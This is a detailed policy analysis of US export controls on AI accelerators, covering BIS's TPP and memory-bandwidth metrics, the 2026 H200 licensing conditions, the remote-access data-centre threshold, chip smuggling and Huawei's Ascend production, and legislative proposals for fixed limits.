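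A chip can also use memory that is not attached to it. Some GPUs read the host processor's memory over a fast link, and some servers share a pool of DRAM over a network. A maker might leave this traffic out of the memory figure because it travels over a link, and out of the interconnect figure because it comes from memory. Two notes in the rule prevent this by requiring the exporter to include in total DRAM bandwidth any memory bandwidth missing from the interconnect figure, wherever the DRAM is and however the chip reaches it.

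Suppose a GPU has 6,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth and a 900 GB/s link to the host's memory. The exporter would normally report the link as interconnect, so total DRAM bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s and the chip qualifies. If the exporter left the link out of the interconnect figure, it would count towards DRAM bandwidth, and the chip would not qualify at 6,900 GB/s. BIS therefore sees the 900 GB/s either way, but only the DRAM total has a limit, so a designer could put extra memory behind a link and keep the chip eligible. This matters less than it would in 3A090 itself, because BIS can see the interconnect figure in the application and refuse the licence.

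Interconnect bandwidth counts both directions and all of the chip's inputs and outputs, including the connection to the host computer, but excludes traffic to other integrated circuits in the same package. These definitions settle most of the questions that Biren and TSMC had in 2022 and that Intel's notice, as reported, left open in 2025. By this count, an H200 has 1,028 GB/s, the same as an H20.

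Excluding the links inside a package does little to weaken BIS's control, because joining more dies raises the package's TPP. If one die reads HBM through its neighbour, that traffic still counts toward the DRAM total under the second note, because it is not interconnect. A chip with no DRAM that keeps its working data in on-chip memory has a DRAM total of zero, however fast that memory is.

### Why a chip made only for China does not qualify

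The January policy removes most of the reason to design a chip just for China by tying sales there to sales at home:

TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The right-hand side covers the same product from its first US commercial shipment to the date of the application. A product with no US buyers has an allowance of zero.

The B30A shows why this condition matters. On the reported figures, its TPP was at most about 14,000, and its memory bandwidth, at half that of a full Blackwell chip, would have been about 4,000 GB/s. Both are below the limits, but Nvidia had planned the chip for China and had no American sales to set against exports. Nvidia also said the H20 had no market outside China, so if BIS applied the same condition to that weaker chip, a Chinese company could obtain H200s more easily than H20s.

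In its summary of the rule, BIS adds that the chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. The binding text does not include this condition. Read literally, that text would allow a chip launched later, once enough Americans had bought it.

In a second mismatch, BIS explains the 50% limit in terms of shipments, but the binding text sets it in terms of TPP. For a single product, the two measures give the same limit, but counting TPP would allow more units if a maker sold China a slower version under the same name. Applicants must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, which gives BIS a chance to notice such a version.

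Under the allowance, a company that had shipped a million H200s to American customers could apply to send half a million to China. The allowance grows with every sale in America, so it does more to exclude chips that sell poorly there than to limit those that sell well. Outside the policy, a maker can still design a China-only chip that needs no licence if it stays below the 3A090 thresholds and the bandwidth limits in the letters.

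The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. BIS has in effect turned IFP's 2025 argument, that each H20 took the place of a better chip for someone else, into a licence condition. Compliance is hard to check because a foundry can usually put a wafer to another use. The term "foundry capacity" also does not obviously include HBM, although every H200 uses HBM that could have gone into a newer chip.

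### Laboratory tests and conditions on use

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package are no higher than the exporter stated in its application to BIS. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It may choose a representative sample from a batch to test.

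SemiAnalysis doubted in 2022 that the government could verify whether Biren had disabled a link, but a laboratory that has the chip is much better able to check. However, TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs seldom reach. DeepSeek's training run, for instance, used less than half of its chips' 16-bit peak. A high measurement can therefore prove that an exporter understated a chip's performance, but a low one doesn't rule out a higher peak. The laboratory also has to check the design, for example how many arithmetic units are active, at what clock rate they run, and whether a customer could switch on the rest.

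Because H200s must be tested in the United States, those made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on the way to China. That fits the rest of the policy, since shipments from third countries still face a presumption of denial. It also gives the government an obvious point at which to collect the 25% of revenue that Trump had announced.

Several conditions cover how the chips are used after delivery. The buyer cannot be a military user or use the chips for weapons work, and it must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

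If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the licence without BIS's agreement. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model, as many Chinese developers do. BIS has no easy way to establish which chips a developer used, and by the time it found a breach, the weights would already be public.

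### Licences, Beijing and unlicensed chips

BIS expected the change to bring in 100 more licence applications a year. It does not have to approve them, and even if it does, Beijing may not let the chips in. Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, but China gives up more by refusing the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed and 20% more memory bandwidth.

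Chinese buyers also had other sources. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If that figure includes the power their servers use, it corresponds to roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million chips.

Public trade data provide part of the evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far too much for ordinary servers and about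 the price of AI servers.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in the statistics for 2026. At $400,000 per eight-GPU server, that is about 220,000 chips. The public figures therefore support large-scale smuggling, but they account for only a fraction of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's private sources. Even 220,000 chips is far more than the 5,000 to 6,000 H20s that Nvidia sold under licence.

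### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip it does not possess by renting time on one in Malaysia over the internet. According to a client alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. A data centre abroad could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips they could not lawfully have imported.

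According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the BIS rule of November 19, 2026 narrows this freedom by controlling the movement of chips, without formally declaring remote access an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre anywhere abroad that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

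A data centre that acquires its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese customers also needs a licence once it passes the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. An owner also cannot avoid the licence requirement by building American chips into a foreign-made system. Many export rules ignore American content below a certain share of a product's value, but this one has no such minimum.

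Applications receive case-by-case review. A separate part of the same rule covers foundries and the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that now need a licence for advanced chips in general.

### The 758th H200

Aggregate TPP is the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each. For the H200:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824
758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

The 758th chip takes the data centre over the threshold. That is a small installation, about 95 servers with eight GPUs each. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips come in racks of 72. A GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, so a rack has 2.88 million and the fifth rack crosses the threshold. A GB300 has faster 4-bit arithmetic, which raises its TPP to about 60,000, so the third rack crosses it.

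DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s. The same run would take just under five months on 757 H200s, or probably somewhat less because the H200 has faster links and memory. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of that class abroad without anyone needing a licence under this threshold. A single data centre of this size would be too small for the much larger runs behind the leading models of 2026.

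Memory bandwidth does not count towards the threshold, so data centres with the same aggregate TPP can differ widely in how fast they generate text:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips without a licence | Their total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | about 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | about 3,600 TB/s |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 573 | about 3,400 TB/s |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 2,400 TB/s |
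| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1,600 TB/s |

H200s are a better choice than GB300s for a provider that wants to run trained models for Chinese customers. They offer more than twice the memory bandwidth for the same TPP, and decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. GB300s would take up less floor space. They could also make up some of the difference by storing weights in 4 bits, which halves the data to be read compared with 8 bits, but H200s can also store 4-bit weights and convert them during calculation, which reduces that advantage.

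The H20 is a more extreme case because it is outside 3A090. Morrison Foerster lists the data-centre control as covering only 3A090, the related entry for computers and a few connected items. A foreign data centre could apparently rent any number of H20s, each with 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, to Chinese companies.

BIS says it wants to limit computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, so it considers inference relevant. It probably left out memory bandwidth for convenience. Exporters already calculate TPP for every chip they classify, and adding it up across a building takes one multiplication per product. Separate totals for memory and arithmetic would have created two thresholds to dispute instead of one. Because each chip comes with its own memory, a limit on the number of arithmetic units also restrains inference to some degree, though unevenly.

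### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if they are linked only digitally. Otherwise, an operator could stay under the threshold by putting 700 H200s in each of ten buildings and connecting them.

Large cloud companies run most of their sites roughly this way, so the definition could cover a company's entire network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That would make the total easier to prove and might remove the link between sites.

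The definition is based on how the facilities are connected and does not mention who rents them, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators. Slow connections between the sites would make training awkward but would hardly affect inference, since each site can run its own copies of the model and serve its own users. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move their training to China and run inference abroad, a split that such a threshold encourages.

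BIS's explanation is also somewhat unclear about whose use counts. One sentence refers to computing power provided to "an entity" with a Chinese parent, another to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese customers each rent 200 H200s in one building, together they use about 16 million TPP, although none comes near 12 million alone. The word "aggregate" suggests that BIS would add their use together, and a cautious operator will assume that it would.

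### The quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. BIS had issued that rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last week of the Biden administration. It also measured computing power by adding up TPP, and it gave most countries outside a group of close allies a fixed allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Smaller orders could use a licence exception of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer. The White House equated that limit with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

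| Limit | TPP | In H200s | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, one country | 790 million | about 49,900 | chips shipped there in three years |
| Diffusion Rule, one small buyer | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | chips shipped in a year |
| November 2026 | 12 million | 757 | computing power provided to Chinese companies |

The Diffusion Rule limited how many chips a country could have, regardless of who used them. A Malaysian university and a Chinese tenant in Kuala Lumpur would have drawn on the same allocation, so the rule would have held back harmless users along with the ones that worried US officials. But BIS could have enforced it mostly from shipping records. The November threshold is lower but applies only to Chinese customers, and a data centre with none can grow without limit under this part of the rule. Enforcing this threshold requires knowing who the customers are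 and who owns them.

Neither rule counts memory bandwidth. Under the Diffusion Rule's allocations, a country that mainly wanted to run models would also have done best with chips that had high memory bandwidth and modest processing power.

### Objections and first effects

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". This unusual wording puts an operator's future purchases at risk but leaves unclear whether continuing to use chips it already owns would break the law. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they had good reason to rely on.

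BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may explain why a rule with so many consequences for cloud companies leaves basic terms unsettled, though it has no bearing on whether the threshold is a good one.

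An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, will be difficult to police. BIS considers these systems harmless, but the GPUs that run them can also train a language model. A data-centre operator that respects its tenants' confidentiality sees little more than their power use and network traffic. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an obvious use for the exemption and also develops large language models.

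Nanos and colleagues point to a gap in the control, since Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The control applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip installed in Texas has presumably undergone none of these.

The commercial effects came within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia asked its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly warned buyers in the region that they could not fill existing orders, some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It is hard to say how much of that the 12,000,000 threshold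 caused, because the licence requirement for shipments to those countries took effect on the same day and would have stopped many deliveries by itself.

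## Chip designs that the present metrics measure badly

BIS based its limits on Nvidia and AMD processors with stacks of HBM beside them. Designers have since arranged memory and arithmetic units in other ways. Most of these chips still exceed at least one threshold, but TPP and total DRAM bandwidth can be a poor guide to their performance.

### Memory on the processor die

SRAM is fast memory that designers build into the processor die. Each bit takes six transistors, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor, so most chips have only a little SRAM. The American company Groq designed an inference chip whose only memory is SRAM. According to Groq's published specifications, the first version has 230 MB of SRAM and reads it at 80 TB/s, 17 times as fast as an H200 reads its HBM.

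A model with 70 GB of weights needs 305 of these chips. If the chips run one after another, each processing its own share of the layers, reading the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds per token, compared with 14.6 milliseconds on a single H200. Passing data between the chips takes additional time.

The chip is still controlled because of its TPP. It performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of about 725 square millimetres, for a TPP of 6,000 and a performance density of 8.3. But its total DRAM bandwidth is zero, and it has no separate memory whose bandwidth density BIS could measure. With enough American sales, it would qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy, even though its memory bandwidth is twelve times the policy's limit for DRAM.

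A designer could also leave out most of the arithmetic units. At 80 TB/s, a chip with 8-bit weights reads 80 trillion weights per second and needs one multiply-accumulate for each. That gives a TPP of 2 × 80 × 8 = 1,280, which is outside 3A090 at any performance density. Such a chip would serve one user at a time very fast, but would be good only for that.

The transistor count for foundries limits these designs better than the performance thresholds do. At six transistors per bit, 625 MB of SRAM takes 30 billion transistors, with none left for logic. But the count applies to each package, and these systems already use hundreds of packages.

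Cerebras, another American company, makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. It advertises 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Even if nine tenths of that speed came from skipping zeros, which BIS doesn't count, the TPP would be 200,000, so the processor is clearly controlled.

Nvidia has now adopted the approach. It acquired Groq's architecture for $20 billion and made the Groq 3 LPU, which has no HBM, part of its Vera Rubin platform, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). manishklach (2026), a technical blog, expects SRAM chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. The reason is the size of the attention cache, which for one user's 4,000 tokens on a 70-billion-weight Llama model would fill six of Groq's original chips. It therefore makes sense to keep the caches in a GPU's HBM and only the shared weights in SRAM.

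### Separate chips for prompts and answers

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, so a company can save money by using a different chip for each. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill. It has 128 GB of GDDR7 and about 2,000 GB/s of bandwidth, a quarter of the B200's bandwidth. The chip's release is planned for late 2026, according to Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*.

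The existing rules cover a prefill chip such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX. Nvidia advertises 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for it. If a third of that comes from skipping zeros, the chip's TPP is 80,000, almost four times the January 2026 ceiling. Its performance density is at least 93, since a single die cannot be larger than 858 square millimetres. Its GDDR7 memory chips are far below the limit for memory bandwidth density, but that does not affect whether the finished product is controlled.

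The decode half is harder to control. A chip with modest arithmetic and very fast memory can stay outside 3A090, as the H20 did, and only the unpublished limits in the April 2025 letters restrict it. The prefill and decode chips don't need to share a circuit board, because the attention cache that passes between them after prefill can be sent quickly over a network. For 10,000 tokens of the same Llama model, the cache is 3.3 GB, which a 50 GB/s connection carries in less than a tenth of a second.

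Huawei uses the same compute die in two chips, the Ascend 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. The research group Epoch AI puts the 950PR's memory bandwidth at 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT's at 4 TB/s. Both chips perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so they have the same TPP, 8,000, and the same density, about 10, despite the difference in bandwidth.

### DRAM bonded to logic

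In hybrid bonding, a manufacturer presses two pieces of silicon together so that copper pads on their faces join without solder. With pads 10 micrometres apart, a square millimetre has room for 10,000. If a tenth of them each carried one gigabit per second, that square millimetre would transfer 125 GB/s, at least 15 times as much as an HBM3 stack transfers per square millimetre. The DRAM cells would probably limit bandwidth before the connections did.

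This interests Chinese engineers because it could make up for older logic. In late 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposed bonding 18-nanometre DRAM to 14-nanometre logic and said such a chip would perform 120 trillion operations per second. If those are 16-bit operations, the TPP is 1,920. With slightly more than 600 square millimetres of logic, the chip would be outside 3A090 whatever its memory bandwidth. If the logic used planar transistors, its area would not count, and the density formula would divide by zero. The TPP limit of 4,800 would still apply.

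Total DRAM bandwidth includes this memory, because BIS counts DRAM wherever it is. However, the limit on total DRAM bandwidth is part of the licence review policy, not of 3A090 itself. The limit on memory bandwidth density does not apply, because it excludes packages whose dominant function is processing.

None of these numbers matters for a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells at home. The controls that affect such a chip are on equipment, and they leave out tools for hybrid bonding. That gap may already matter. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), which summarises stockbrokers' research, describes a Huawei memory stack of five hybrid-bonded wafer layers, with 4,096 data lines and the memory controller inside. At only 2 gigabits per second per line, 4,096 lines carry 1,024 GB/s, more than an HBM3 stack whose lines run three times as fast. Huawei can therefore get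 high bandwidth without especially fast circuits. According to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), Huawei will present a paper on its HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, which should show how much of this description is right.

### Memory attached to a useless processor

Some packages are deliberately designed so that the metrics measure them badly. SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that the trade in HBM attached to trivial processors had ended, but *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that it continues. One smuggler runs a design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong classified as processors. Couriers take them across the border, and workshops heat them until the solder softens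 and the memory comes off, though many stacks crack or warp.

The TPP and performance density of such a package are close to zero. Measuring its total DRAM bandwidth would expose it immediately, because a legitimate design would not pair several hundred dollars' worth of HBM with a processor that cannot use it. But BIS applies that measure only to chips already under 3A090 and, through the letters, to a few named companies. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so the size of the trade is unknown.

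### Many weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks in one high-speed network. Nvidia's nearest equivalent, the NVL72, connects 72 GPUs. A 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, less than a third of a GB200's, and Tom's Hardware lists its memory bandwidth as 3.2 TB/s. But the CloudMatrix's aggregate TPP is 4.8 million, compared with 2.9 million for an NVL72 with GB200s, and its aggregate memory bandwidth is about twice as high. It also draws roughly four times as much power, which matters less in China than where electricity is scarce.

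CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* makes a similar point about the first AI chip rule, arguing that BIS underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, even if this was very inefficient. The November 2026 rule uses aggregate TPP, which does capture such systems. It would take three CloudMatrix-sized systems to exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million. However, the rule counts only controlled chips in data centres abroad, so an operator could connect any number of chips with a TPP of 1,599 each and still have an aggregate TPP of zero under the rule.

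The table compares the designs, using commonly published figures for Groq, Cerebras and Nvidia. The Ascend 960DT is due in early 2027.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Total DRAM bandwidth | What the numbers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq LPU, first version | 6,000 | 8.3 | 0 | 80 TB/s of SRAM |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | at least 200,000 | at least 4.3 | 0 on the wafer | 21,000 TB/s of SRAM |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | at least 80,000 | at least 93 | about 2,000 GB/s | use with a separate decode chip |
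| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | about 10 | 1,600 GB/s | use with the 950DT |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | about 10 | 4,000 GB/s | little |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | about 9 | 3,200 GB/s | links to 383 others |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | about 16,000 | not known | 9,600 GB/s | little |

The last row shows why BIS needs more than one number. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports the chip's memory bandwidth as announced by Huawei, which is twice the H200's even though the two chips have the same TPP.

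### Software that needs less bandwidth

Software also affects how fast a chip can run a model at a given bandwidth. Quantisation stores the model's weights in fewer bits, so the processor has less to read. In Chen's tests, going from 16 to 4 bits made decoding up to 3.6 times as fast.

DeepSeek's models compress the attention cache. According to Zhao and colleagues, the cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token in DeepSeek-V3, compared with 516 kilobytes in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, that is 9 GB instead of 66 GB. DeepSeek-V3 can also predict one extra token at each step and check it during the next pass through the weights. According to its technical report, 85 to 90% of these predictions were correct, which raised output to 1.8 times the normal speed.

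An Ascend 950PR running a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights can generate at most 46 tokens per second for one user. An H20 can generate at most 57 with 8-bit weights, so better software makes up for most of a 60% shortfall in bandwidth. The H20 can also use 4-bit weights, which restores the original gap. A fixed bandwidth limit therefore preserves a relative handicap but permits more output every year as software improves. Longer contexts and longer chains of reasoning offset some of this gain.

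### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reaches this figure by working out how many chips each source of memory can support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower DRAM, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
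| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips use no HBM. Epoch AI infers this partly from an image of the 950PR in which the memory seems too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations, but the split between chips is much less certain.

Measured by TPP, the Ascend output equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. Like the November rule, that comparison ignores memory bandwidth. The Ascends would have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million TB/s. If each of Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips has at least the 8 TB/s of a B300, Huawei's total bandwidth is at most about 8% of Nvidia's. Huawei therefore trails by somewhat less in decode than in arithmetic, before accounting for its weaker software.

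Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 Ascend chips, almost the same as Epoch AI, while the head of BIS gave a figure of 200,000 advanced chips. Patel and colleagues considered the official figure far too low, and it may have left out chips built from TSMC's dies. A count based on the known stock of dies and memory is more convincing than an estimate without a published method.

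Forecasts also differ on how many AI chips Chinese HBM can support in 2026. Patel and colleagues forecast 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million units of domestic HBM, which it counted as complete stacks, and assumed that 70% of the packaged chips would work, giving about 600,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is close to the lower forecast, which later news about CXMT also supports.

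Patel and colleagues predicted Huawei's response to the shortage less accurately. They dismissed slower DRAM as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, and thought Huawei could not reach a million chips without more foreign HBM. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei passed a million by using slower DRAM in a chip that handles only prefill.

The supply of processor dies is also uncertain. Bloomberg's sources, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, put Huawei's target for 2026 at up to 1.6 million dies. Epoch AI believes the 950 and the 910C each contain two compute dies, so its estimate requires 3 million dies. Either Huawei has raised its target considerably, or it is drawing on old stock, or the estimate is too high.

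### CXMT's yields and Huawei's unnamed supplier

In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's H200. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like HBM3 than like SK Hynix's HBM3E.

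Small differences in skill produce large differences in yield because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack succeeds 97% of the time, 69% of the stacks work, but at 90% per layer only 28% do. The gap in quality between CXMT and SK Hynix may therefore be smaller than the gap in their yields, and CXMT could improve quickly. For now, CXMT needs two to three times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each good stack.

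CXMT is also working on a DRAM cell that takes up a third less area at the same line width. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reports that CXMT has validated samples and plans its first products around the end of 2026, while Micron considers the design uneconomic. With lines 21 nanometres wide, such a cell would measure about 0.0018 square micrometres. That is below both the limit BIS set in December 2024 (0.0019) and its January 2025 replacement (0.0026), so the DRAM counts as advanced under the rules for memory factories. The 18-nanometre half-pitch limit, which BIS dropped in 2024, would not have covered it.

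It is not clear who makes the memory in Huawei's 950DT. Huawei calls the memory HiZQ 2.0 and presents it as its own technology, but has not disclosed a manufacturer. Tom's Hardware named CXMT as Huawei's partner. Downing (2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

Accounts of the next chip's memory conflict. CFi.CN's broker research presents the 960's memory as Huawei's own design. The Information reports, according to Stan, that Huawei has told customers the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to obtain it themselves. Stockbrokers have an interest in good news about Chinese suppliers, and smugglers have an interest in making their trade seem indispensable. But Huawei would be unlikely to ask customers to find restricted memory if it could make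 enough. Both accounts could be partly true if Huawei has a working design but cannot yet produce it in quantity.

### Packaging in China

Huawei depends on advanced packaging more than Nvidia does because its foundry, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC. The 950 has two compute dies of around 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Huawei promises in its roadmap to reach four times the 950's performance by 2028, and Epoch AI calculates that a denser process will contribute only about 20%. The rest has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, so a single assembly failure will destroy more good silicon.

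Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's dies, work that Korean memory makers do themselves, so a control aimed only at CXMT would miss part of the production chain. Assembly also seems slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JPMorgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of a wafer to the packaged chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes. The eight months include SMIC's fabrication as well as packaging. Long production times delay an increase in output, but they do not cap it the way a memory shortage does.

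### Whether memory is still the limit

At the end of 2026, HBM still limits how many chips China can make for decode and training, and prices are the best evidence of this. In September, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, up 20 to 50% in two months. The 950PR cost about 80,000 yuan. Since the two use the same compute die, most of the $25,000 difference presumably reflects the 950DT's faster memory and how scarce it is.

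Stan quotes a Shenzhen broker who put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. CXMT's decision to start production at such poor yields also makes sense only if buyers are short of memory.

The shortage raises costs as well as limiting volume. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and found that the chip offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the price Reuters reported, the chip offers only about half as much.

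Other Chinese chipmakers compete with Huawei for the same HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, and Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its shipments to ByteDance, reaching 100,000 chips. Counting only Huawei's output therefore understates China's total, but Huawei cannot assume it will get all domestic HBM.

HBM is not the only constraint. The price of the 950PR also rose by about a third in 2026, although it probably contains no HBM, so other DRAM or processor dies must be scarce too. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, as saying the company could not meet even Chinese demand. Huawei had just cut its largest planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. The broadcaster's experts blamed both production capacity and HBM.

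Epoch AI expects the memory limit to loosen by 2028 as Chinese production grows. It forecasts that Nvidia's lead in usable HBM supply will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three-fold to nine-fold. On that forecast, even smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028. The estimate measures output by TPP, so it probably understates how much the extra memory would help with inference.

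## Proposals for keeping thresholds meaningful

If Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI expects, a bandwidth limit that makes sense in 2026 may be out of date by 2028. Some proposals made since 2025 would fix the limits in law, where neither BIS nor a chipmaker could easily change them. Others would adjust the limits automatically, or would stop assessing chips individually.

To compare the proposals, suppose a company launches a data-centre chip in 2026 with a TPP of 1,500, a die of 400 square millimetres, 96 GB of HBM with 3,800 GB/s of bandwidth, and links that carry 400 GB/s. The chip is outside ECCN 3A090 because its TPP is below 1,600. The April 2025 letters would restrict it only if its maker had received one.

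Like the H20, this chip combines high memory bandwidth with reduced arithmetic speed, but it gives up even more arithmetic speed. When running a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights for a single user, it can generate up to 54 tokens per second, compared with 48 on an H100, which has more than ten times its arithmetic speed. It needs at least 7.5 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt, which an H100 can do in 0.7 seconds, so a sensible buyer would use other chips to process prompts.

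### Limits written into law

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American buyers priority. Its policy statement in the Congressional Record (2025) called for denying licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for withholding weaker chips from countries of concern while American customers were waiting for them. The Senate Banking Committee's text also covered chips by bandwidth, using the three limits from Intel's notice: 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links and 1,700 GB/s for the sum. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* notes that the act would have applied to the H20. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) recounts that the Senate passed the act, but Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

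Its successor sorts chips into two tiers, and a chip falls into a tier if it meets any one of that tier's conditions. The numbers below come from the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced on April 30.

| Tier | Conditions | Consequence for China |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800; TPP of 2,400 with density of 1.6; TPP of 1,600 with density of 3.2; or any of the three bandwidth limits | licence, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
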